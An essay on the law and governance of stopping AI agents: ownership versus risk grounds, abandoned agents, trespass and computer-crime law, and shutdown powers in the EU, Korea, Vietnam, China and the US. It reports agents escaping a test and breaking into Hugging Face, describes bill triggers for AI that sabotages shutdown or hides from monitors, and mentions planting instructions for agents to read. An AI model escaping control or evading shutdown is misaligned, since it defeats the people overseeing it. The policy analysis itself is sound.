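Exposure to harm is the hardest of these to use. The supplier has the best reason to want the agent stopped, but to be safe it would also stop some genuine orders. The retailer has the opposite bias. So exposure is a good reason to listen to someone's warning, but a weaker reason to let that person decide.

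On a weekday afternoon, the two rankings largely agree. On the ownership ground, the retailer comes first, then any employee it has authorised. On the risk ground, the employee and her managers come first, because they can check the orders and take over the urgent ones. The EU AI Act also relies on the operator, at least for high-risk systems. Perez reports that the operator must suspend a system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

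At midnight, the two grounds rank the parties differently. The retailer still comes first on ownership, although everyone who works there is asleep. Once the supplier has called with evidence, the cloud company moves to first on risk reduction, because that company can halt both the queued and the emailed orders without affecting other customers. The developer comes second because, if the developer refused the retailer's requests, the queue would keep running.

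The ownership and risk grounds also differ if the employee wakes up, sees the false orders and calls her manager, who tells her to leave the agent alone because the supplier will fix it. She owns no part of the agent, and the manager has withdrawn her authority to stop it. The risk ground still lets her pause it, though she may lose her job for doing so. Perez imagines a more extreme case, where an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. Few people would say the child needs the account holder's permission to intervene, but the oven has no button she can press without that permission.

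The developer's position changes most between the two rankings. Suppose the developer wants to retire an old model to save money, and the retailer's agent is working well. The ownership ground allows this once any promised notice has run out, because the developer owns the weights. The risk ground provides no reason to stop the agent and, if pharmacies depend on it, a good reason to delay. An operator who dislikes the risk ground on Friday night may therefore welcome it when the developer wants to retire the model.

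The main weakness of ranking the parties by risk is that the ranking depends on facts that people will dispute while the agent keeps running. Ownership is easier to look up. The parties can get much of the benefit of both approaches by agreeing beforehand whose decision takes priority. The retailer could give the cloud company and its suppliers a night telephone number, and authorise the cloud company to pause all orders except insulin if nobody answers within fifteen minutes. On Friday, that wait would let through about 1,100 more false orders, far fewer than if everyone waited until Monday.

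### Agents with no clear owner

An agent may keep running after its operator has disappeared, leaving no operator to contact about stopping it. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, fears that such agents will pile up like space junk unless somebody settles "under what authority to turn them off".

In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode, Zittrain describes how someone could buy ten years of computing in advance, start an agent and walk away. He imagines a "curse": a person with a grudge pays $500 for an agent that makes an enemy miserable wherever she appears online, and the agent continues even after the buyer has forgotten the quarrel.

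Basing the authority to stop an agent on ownership leads to an awkward answer to Zittrain's question. The man who launched the agent may stop it, if he can be found. If he has abandoned it, property law generally allows the next person who takes possession of it to become its owner, and that person could shut it down or keep it running. The company that sold the computing may remove the agent if its contract covers harassment, but otherwise it has promised ten years of service to a customer it can no longer reach.

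The risk ground more directly justifies letting anyone suitably placed stop the agent, because it is harming someone and no operator would lose by the stop. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), a colleague of Zittrain's compares agents to canines, noting that a person bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner but a person bitten by a wolf has no one to sue. A wolf also has no owner to object when somebody stops it. But people may depend on an abandoned agent, such as one that still reminds several hundred patients to take their medicine. The patients' loss has no weight under the ownership ground because they do not own the agent, but under the risk ground it is a reason to find a replacement first.

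Some agents may be hard to stop, no matter who has the authority to do so. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that hold the cryptographic keys to their own resources and run on decentralised networks that no single party can override. Zittrain thinks that turning off an entire blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, to stop one agent would be excessive and might be impossible. *On the Loose*, an essay from Hyperdimensional, argues that such agents are vulnerable because large models are expensive to run, so an agent without an owner has to keep paying for computing. Ownership and risk reduction both allow a seller to refuse its money. One refusal achieves little if a hundred other sellers will accept the money, just as the retailer can get round one cloud company by renting from another.

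Whoever runs a copy of a published model is usually in charge of it. Publishing the weights removes the developer's veto, because the developer cannot refuse requests that never reach its machines. If the retailer ran such a model on its own computers, it would hold almost every veto itself. The developer might still know the most about the model's faults, so under the risk-reduction justification it should warn people about them even though it cannot stop the copies.

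Theft is the one case where ownership gives a clearer answer than risk reduction. The developer still owns the rights in stolen weights and the thief has no right to use them, so the developer may demand that every copy be stopped, even a harmless one. Risk reduction justifies stopping only the copies that threaten harm. But the developer has no contract with the thief, and Crootof notes that remote interference would be a crime without a contract permitting it. The developer therefore has a strong claim to have the copy stopped, but generally needs a court or the company hosting the copy to stop it.

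Zittrain would rather prevent these disputes when people launch their agents. Internet routers discard a packet of data after a set number of hops so misdirected packets do not circulate forever. He suggests agents should likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts them, and each should carry something like a licence plate so the authorities can trace whoever launched it.

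A step limit avoids the question of authority because the owner agrees to the shutdown before disappearing. Under Virginia law, an automatic restriction such as a step limit is not electronic self-help if it operates whether or not anyone has breached the contract, according to LegalFix's *Electronic regulation of performance*, a copy of the relevant section. Someone who wanted an agent to do harm would leave the limit out, so step limits would work only if the companies that sell computing refused to run agents without them.

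## Whether outsiders may stop an agent that is not theirs

The supplier cannot count on the retailer's agent reaching a step limit, because there may not be one. The supplier can refuse the agent's orders on its own servers, and its rights over its own equipment are enough to justify that. It might also be able to break into the rented server where the agent runs and stop it there. That would interfere with the retailer's and the cloud company's property, so the supplier would need a justification other than ownership.

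### Blocking an agent on one's own servers

In Hohfeld's terms, the supplier ordinarily has a liberty to block the retailer's login and filter the agent's emails. It would also want a claim that the agent stay out, so that it could go to court if the agent got in another way.

American firms have looked for such a claim in trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property against interference. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge collected auction listings with a program that accessed eBay's website about 100,000 times a day. eBay blocked the program's network addresses, and Bidder's Edge switched to others. The requests made up at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic and did not bring the site down. The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because other firms would otherwise have copied it.

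The California Supreme Court narrowed the tort three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff and had evaded Intel's attempts to block him. As Perez explains, the court held that the tort does not cover a message that neither damages the receiving computer nor impairs its functioning. Intel's staff lost time reading the emails, but its computers worked as well as before.

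The supplier would probably lose under this rule. The purchasing agent sends 4,500 orders an hour, or 108,000 a day, which is close to the rate in eBay's case. A modern server would easily handle that load, which is little more than one request a second. The agent does far more damage than Bidder's Edge did, because it ties up stock and drives customers away, but the tort protects the supplier's computer, not its stock.

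The supplier may still block the agent. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard summary of American law, an owner usually cannot sue over harmless meddling with a movable thing but may use reasonable force to prevent it. The Restatement treats that privilege as enough protection.

A court may still forbid a block. LinkedIn blocked the data firm hiQ from copying its members' public profiles, but hiQ obtained a court order against the block, and an appeals court twice upheld that order. LinkedIn won only after more than five years, under its user agreement. hiQ then accepted a permanent injunction and, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), $500,000 in damages. Perez notes that LinkedIn won through contract and settlement, and that no court recognised a right to exclude. A cautious supplier would therefore write the right to block automated orders into its portal's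 terms.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The leading case on AI agents concerns the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon first told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's site, even for users who had given it permission to use their accounts.

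On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The Assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's own computer then contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

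Amazon asked for the ban again, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then blocked Meta's Muse from its store and went back to court against Perplexity. Amazon says the behavior of Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company told the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling was only a preliminary judgment about Amazon's chances of winning, and it depended on how the servers communicate, so new facts about them could change the result.

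Amazon can still block agents that it recognises, but for now it can't rely on the anti-hacking statutes against an agent that it can't tell apart from a customer. The court left open contract and tort claims, and said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments printed with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks website owners need a legal power to exclude to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim too much under it.

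The anti-hacking statute would probably not help the supplier either. A court might not apply the Perplexity ruling, because the retailer's agent contacts the portal from a rented server rather than through a user's browser. But the statute covers only intentional access without permission, and the agent has a valid login. Even after revoking that login, the supplier would have trouble showing that a retailer who was asleep intended the agent to find another way in.

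### Stopping agents without knowing whose they are

In July 2026 some 700 of the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and told the police. When it published its account, it still did not know which model the agents ran on. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

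Hugging Face did not need to know who owned the agents, because it was removing intruders from its own machines. A householder can likewise throw out a burglar without learning his name first. Hugging Face's property rights supported it, as an outsider, against the agents' owner, and would have done so equally if the agents had belonged to a criminal gang or to nobody.

This authority extended only to Hugging Face's own systems. Removing the agents from them did not shut the agents down, and they could in principle have moved on to another victim. Hugging Face says the agents worked through many short-lived computing environments, with their instructions posted on public services. To shut them down, the company would have had to attack machines belonging to businesses that may have done nothing wrong.

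Other firms' rules also limited how Hugging Face could defend itself. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and so blocked its requests. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A smaller victim might not have had the hardware to do that.

### Necessity and who pays

An outsider who wants to stop an agent on someone else's server could appeal to necessity, the legal doctrine that permits interfering with another's property to prevent a greater harm. The classic American cases concern boats kept at other people's docks during storms.

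In 1904, Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a sudden storm struck. He tied his boat to Putnam's private dock, but Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. A dock owner may normally cast off a trespasser's boat, but in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908) the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity could justify the mooring, in which case Putnam would be liable for the damage.

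Necessity therefore gave Ploof both a liberty to tie up the boat and a claim that Putnam leave it alone. If the supplier could rely on the same doctrine, the retailer would have no right to restart its agent while the danger lasted, so the two could not lawfully keep stopping and restarting it.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept it tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the ship battered the dock, causing $500 of damage. Minnesota's highest court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipping company pay for the damage, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

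If a court applied *Vincent* to the supplier, the supplier might be right to stop the agent and still owe the retailer $50,000 for a lost weekend. This liability would discourage frivolous stops, since the supplier would act only to avoid a larger loss. But it would also discourage a stranger with nothing of her own to protect from stepping in to help the supplier.

*Vincent* is a poor match in one respect, because the dock did not endanger the ship, whereas the agent is the source of the danger. The German Civil Code treats these situations separately. Under section 904, a person may interfere with a thing that is not causing the danger only if the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the harm to its owner, who can claim compensation. Under section 228, a person may damage the thing that is causing the danger as long as the damage isn't out of proportion to the danger, and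 he pays only if he caused the danger.

An outsider that stops an agent should not have to pay every time. A supplier that halted only the retailer's faulty program would owe the retailer nothing. If the supplier could stop the program only by taking down a server that other businesses share, it would need a much stronger reason and would have to compensate those businesses.

### Dogs that attack sheep

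The law on dogs and livestock is more specific about when an outsider may destroy someone else's dangerous property. In England, the Animals Act 1971 gives a farmer a defence if he is sued for killing a dog that was attacking his livestock or about to attack it, provided he had no other reasonable way to stop it. Once the attack is over, he may kill the dog only if it is still nearby, nobody has it under control, and there is no practical way to find out whose it is. He need only reasonably believe that these conditions are met, but he must tell the police within 48 hours.

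The Act limits this defence to owners of the livestock or the land and anyone acting with their authority. Pennsylvania's dog law is broader and lets anyone kill a dog they see pursuing or wounding a farm animal. Both rules are closer to the risk ground than to the ownership ground, because neither requires the dog owner's consent. But the English rule still gives priority to the person whose animals are in danger.

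Under the English standard, the supplier should not disable the retailer's agent while it can protect itself by blocking the agent from its portal and filtering email. Zittrain imagines a "curse", an agent that torments its target wherever she appears online. She has a better case for disabling the agent because she doesn't control the sites it uses. The rule for the period after an attack would also suit abandoned agents. If an agent has stopped doing harm for the moment, an outsider should look for its operator before doing anything drastic, and should report what she did.

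The supplier sees only a login, so it could disable the wrong program if it followed a rule that works for a farmer, who can see which dog is chasing his sheep.

### Robots and drones

Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, consider it obvious in most cases that people may use force against a robot that physically attacks them, so they concentrate on robots that trespass or appear to be spying. A person can be wrong about what a drone is doing and still have acted reasonably. Froomkin and Colangelo think people should have quite broad freedom to defend their privacy, because going to court is impractical while a drone is hovering outside the window.

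The drone's value limits that freedom. In GE's interview *Robot Law*, Froomkin explains that self-defence of this kind is a defence against the owner's claim for damage. The defender must quickly and reasonably weigh the drone's value against the harm it might do, so "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it". The robotics lawyer Ryan Calo is more cautious. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, he says the law generally disfavours self-help and would probably require a physical threat to a person, or perhaps to property, to justify it. In one California small claims case, the judge ruled against a man whose son had shot down a neighbour's drone, and thought it made no difference whose land the drone was over.

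The price of the machine matters less with software, because a halted program is usually undamaged and can run again. The greater concern is interrupting its work, such as handling insulin orders, which outsiders often cannot see.

In "Self-Defense Against Robots," A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo identify seven problems in the law on people and robots, according to the University of Miami School of Law. All seven involve uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. They suggest banning armed robots and requiring robots to give clearer notice of their capabilities. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they argue that such markings on drones would calm fears of spying. A purchasing agent could similarly attach a note to each order that gives its operator's emergency number and warns that the agent handles medical supplies. A malicious operator would lie in the note, but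 it would help the supplier on Friday night, who is dealing with an honest retailer it cannot reach.

The drone cases offer little support for breaking into a server. A drone over a householder's garden has come to her, much as the agents came to Hugging Face. Even if she had a right to bring it down, she would have no right to track down and destroy the equipment that controls it.

### Why computer-crime law may forbid defence

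A supplier that believes it is acting proportionately may still commit a crime. According to Cooley, a plaintiff suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A supplier would meet every condition if it guessed the password to the retailer's server, read the files to find the agent and cost the retailer a weekend's sales. Knocking the server offline from outside is no safer legally, because another part of the Act covers sending commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorization.

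The Act has no exception for self-defence. In 2001 the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that a statute does not provide. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019, would have protected some victims from prosecution if they first notified the FBI, but it did not pass. The supplier also could not avoid liability by sending its own AI agent to break in. If such an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, the person directing it is the one who gains access.

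A strict rule makes sense because victims often misjudge where an attack comes from. Attackers commonly work through other people's hijacked computers, so a victim who strikes back may disable a hospital's computer. Public authorities, and the emergency services Holtman has in mind, may need wider powers, but they answer to the public for how they use them.

Intruding on other people's machines can cause harm even when the intentions are good. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to remove a harmful worm called Blaster and install the missing security update. Its traffic clogged networks, including one that the US Navy and Marine Corps relied on.

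An outsider can sometimes stop a program without breaking into the machines it runs on. In 2017 the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that WannaCry, a program that was locking up computers around the world, tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. He registered it for about $10, and WannaCry stopped spreading because it was written to halt if the address responded.

Outsiders can intervene in a similar way with AI agents, because agents act on text they read. The supplier could answer each false order with a notice that the orders look wrong and the portal is closed. Nobody could reasonably object to that, and a well-designed agent would pause. But hiding an instruction to delete the agent's files would be little better than breaking in, even though the supplier would only have put words on its own website.

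### Escalator buttons and train alarms

The retailer could prevent most of these difficulties by agreeing in advance that outsiders may interrupt its agent, since access with permission is not a crime. It would then have to decide what an outsider's signal does. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing its button, but Perez explains that pulling the alarm on a modern train applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

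The escalator's stop button works well when the danger is visible and people know the button is there. After the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to press it. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. In February, more than twenty minutes had passed before anyone stopped the escalator. This one rescue is encouraging but weak evidence that the campaign worked.

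An alarm that only informs somebody can fail in a different way, because people who see no response may take dangerous action themselves. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and could not open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023 about a hundred passengers escaped from a train at Clapham Common in similar circumstances. A supplier that reports false orders and receives only an automatic acknowledgement may likewise be tempted to act rashly, so whoever receives the alarm has to answer it.

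Open access also invites misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Fines deter people only if somebody can identify them, and Perez notes that it may be impossible to tell who pressed an escalator's button. The retailer can identify outsiders by requiring them to sign in before they send a signal.

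The case for open access is stronger when the signal has a small effect. Suppose an hour's pause saves $20,000 if the orders are false and costs the retailer $500 if they are genuine. Letting suppliers trigger the pause does more good than harm if more than one pause in 41 is justified. For the full shutdown considered earlier, which lost $50,000 when it was a mistake, more than one in four had to be justified.

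The supplier should probably have a button that pauses the agent's orders to it for an hour, without affecting the insulin orders, and an alarm for anything larger. If nobody answers the alarm, the pause should continue. The Metropolitan Railway used a similar default in 1898, when crews warned drivers of an obstruction by clipping small explosive charges to the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop, and the rules required him to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

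A stranger with no account should be able to raise an alarm but not stop the agent, because the retailer can't easily hold her responsible for a false alarm. The child at home with an overheating oven is an exception. She can see the danger as plainly as someone beside an escalator can, and switching off an oven at worst spoils dinner, so the oven should have a button that anyone can press.

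## Which public authorities may order an AI system stopped

If nobody responds to the supplier's alarm, the supplier can turn to a court, the police or a regulator. Public bodies can sometimes order people to stop machines that belong to someone else, but few have powers written for AI. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Perez counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, made a private firm carry out a halt, or made firms build in the ability to halt.

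The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The others only allow a service to be suspended or a customer's licence to be ended. None of the forty covers the server an agent's program runs on, so no AI law lets an authority order the cloud company to stop the retailer's server. Yet the cloud company is best placed to act at midnight.

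Many countries, including Britain, Australia, Canada and India, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Authorities there have to rely on general law, which has been used to stop AI systems before. The US Department of Transportation grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after crashes involving its flight-control software, and an Italian court held in 2020 that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders discriminated unlawfully and had to change. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident study, 28 rested on public law and 13 on private law. The supplier could also ask a judge for an emergency order against the retailer, but it would need a recognised legal claim and a judge who was available at the time.

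The table classifies the main powers and duties that are in force or forthcoming. Several are based on a breach of rules rather than on ownership or risk, though legislators often wrote those rules because of a risk.

| Provision | Who decides | What has to happen first | Basis | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Nothing in particular | Ownership or risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
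| EU, Article 26 | Operator | Reason to think the system may present a risk | Risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 79 | National authority | System presents a risk and breaks the Act | Risk and breach | Now |
| EU, Article 82 | National authority | Lawful high-risk system still presents a risk | Risk | Now, with little to act on |
| EU, Article 83 | National authority | Formal breach, such as missing documents | Breach | Now, with little to act on |
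| EU, Article 93 | European Commission | Commission finds the step necessary and appropriate | Risk or breach | Now |
| Korea, Article 60 of the older law | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Risk | Now |
| Korea, Article 40 of the 2026 law | Science minister | Investigation finds a breach of safety duties | Breach | Now |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | Serious incident | Risk | Now |
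| China, 2023 and 2026 rules | Provider, then regulators | Security threat, or refusal to correct a breach | Mostly breach | Now |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider, then public lawyers | Customer disables the labelling of AI content | Breach | Now |

### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state, which the Act does not define. The provider, the firm that supplies the finished system, must build the button, and the operator chooses the overseer. No public authority may press the button or order anyone else to. The overseer needs no particular reason to use it, so an operator can have a system stopped because it no longer wants the system or because it fears the system will hurt somebody.

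Under Article 26, an operator must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. The operator must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. This duty removes the freedom to keep running the system that ownership alone would give the operator. The provision doesn't give the people at risk a claim they can enforce immediately. Article 85 lets them complain to the authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority need only take the complaint into account.

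Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses, such as deciding who gets into a university, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that restocks shops probably belongs to neither group, so the supplier would be in the same position after both dates.

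The powers of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product safety rules, began to apply under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the responsible firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the firm does not, the authority must act itself. Authorities can order a running system stopped only because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that operators already have.

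Article 82 is the EU's clearest example of justifying intervention by risk rather than ownership. Even if a firm owns its system and has followed every rule, the authority must make it address a remaining danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article covers only high-risk systems that comply with the AI Act, and the rules for those systems do not yet apply, so authorities will have little use for it before December 2027. The same is true of Article 83, which deals with missing safety marks and documentation. Article 79 is already more useful, because authorities can use it against practices the Act bans, such as social scoring.

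The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power has also applied since August 2026, and the Commission could use it against the developer of the retailer's model even though the retailer's agent is not high-risk. Restricting or withdrawing the model would be a poor remedy for one retailer's false orders because many other agents run on it, but it makes more sense when the model itself is dangerous.

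### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. The test is the same regardless of who owns the system, and the agency does not have to wait for an accident or prove that anyone broke a rule.

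The science minister may only recommend that firms install the shutdown function, so an agency could order a firm to use a switch the firm never built. The firm might then cite the missing switch as good cause for not complying. And because the power is spread across the whole government, no agency has the job of using it.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, did little to fix this. It lets the science minister order a firm to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into making such shutdowns work.

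Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility between firms and the state more clearly. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and telling the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without first showing that the firm failed to act. Article 35, a transitional rule, gives systems that were running before the law began twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. But the authority can seek to have these systems suspended or terminated as soon as it determines that they risk serious harm, whereas it can act against newer systems only after a serious incident.

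China's rules mainly control information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 rules on AI that imitates human companions add a duty closer to the risk-reduction justification. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Most laws on stopping AI don't require firms to keep records, so a firm can erase the evidence as it shuts the system down.

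### The United States

No American law on AI gives a public authority the power to stop a running system. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see powerful models before release, and it says the arrangement must not be read as a licensing requirement. When the government wanted to end foreign access to two Anthropic models that month, it used export-control law. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, but these laws don't give the offices that receive the reports the power to halt anything.

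The one binding American requirement relies on the provider's authority as owner. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to build in labels that identify AI-generated content. If a provider learns that a customer has altered its system so that it can no longer include the label, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system. In Hohfeld's terms, the provider already had a power to end the licence, and the statute adds a duty to use it for a purpose the provider may not share. Public lawyers can sue a provider that fails to do so.

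The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have gone much further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and requiring them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant halting the model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability in some circumstances. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

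A California State Assembly committee paper defended the bill as modest because it covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and only copies that developers controlled. Downloaded models would not contain a hidden switch. This spared open-source developers but left out the copies that are hardest to stop. The bill was more about the ability to shut models down than the authority to do so, since it gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

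Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the R Street Institute, he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to applying strict standards to even a system's most basic functions, regardless of how it was used. His argument was about whether the evidence of risk was good enough, so it would not have satisfied someone who thought developers should decide because they own the models.

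In Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would supply both the capability and the authority. It covers companies that offer other people access to models costing over $100 million in computing power and that earn at least $500 million a year from them. They would have to be able to take four measures:

- stop the model from producing output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
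- shut the technology down.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, including any of the four. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It could request reconsideration within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

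An incident counts if the system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also counts if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or escapes control. Perez criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. This criticism is fair for the triggers based on deaths and damage, but the others require no injury, so an official could act on a warning sign if someone detected it.

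The definition of losing control is less satisfactory because it covers only systems that pursue a goal their developer or operator did not intend. It might cover a purchasing agent that floods a supplier by mistake, but arguably not one that does so because the retailer operating it wants to ruin the supplier. The second agent could still fall under the damage clause if the developer had not intended the harm, but only once the losses reached $100 million. The bill is therefore weakest when an operator wants a harmful agent to keep running, which is where the ownership and risk grounds conflict most sharply.

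The bill also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its published text dates from 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that the exclusion covers everything its agents did. The better reading is that the exclusion no longer applies once the agents are inside somebody else's computers. The bill supports this reading by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence.

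According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, one supporter argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another thought that developers with good ways to stop their models would win customers that their competitors could not. Lieu introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. The tracking site PolicyRisk showed that ten more members from both parties had joined him and his first cosponsor by 5 October, and it showed no recorded votes. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

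### California tries again

On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed order N-9-26, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order directed a state agency to convene experts, who had two months to recommend changes in the law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026), but it does not itself let anybody shut down a model. One of the experts' tasks was to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works.

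The experts' recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The task described in September concerned a switch that companies would build, and the recommendations also settle who may order its use. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

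Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the experts had in mind several layers of intervention instead of a single switch. They would also cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. The shorter deadline may matter as much as the shutdown power, because officials can do little with that power if they learn of an emergency two weeks later.

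All of this still needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January 2027.

### Why the firm usually decides first

Most of these laws leave the first decision to the firm they regulate. In the EU, an operator judges whether it has reason to suspect a risk. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice promises to withdraw a model with unacceptable risks, but decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable. A Chinese provider must stop its service when it discovers a serious threat. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger and counts only two powers that are triggered by risk and do not depend on the firm's judgement: Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's transitional rule.

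European law gives operators a duty to suspend an AI system, lets authorities step in when a firm fails to act, and lets them override a firm that has broken no rule. Letting the firm act first could be a sign of respect for ownership, but an owner with the right to decide would need no reason, and the state would have to accept the decision. These provisions would be very strange if legislators thought the decision belonged to the owner.

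A better explanation is that the regulator relies on the firm's knowledge. The retailer knows whether it has planned a promotion, and the developer knows how its model behaved in testing. The regulator initially knows neither, so it makes sense to let the firms act first and correct them if they are wrong.

But the duty to stop often does not fall on whoever knows the most, so knowledge cannot be the whole reason for it. European operators cannot inspect the model and must look for dangers using the provider's instructions. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, while the company that built the system, which may be the only one able to stop it, keeps little more than a duty to cooperate.

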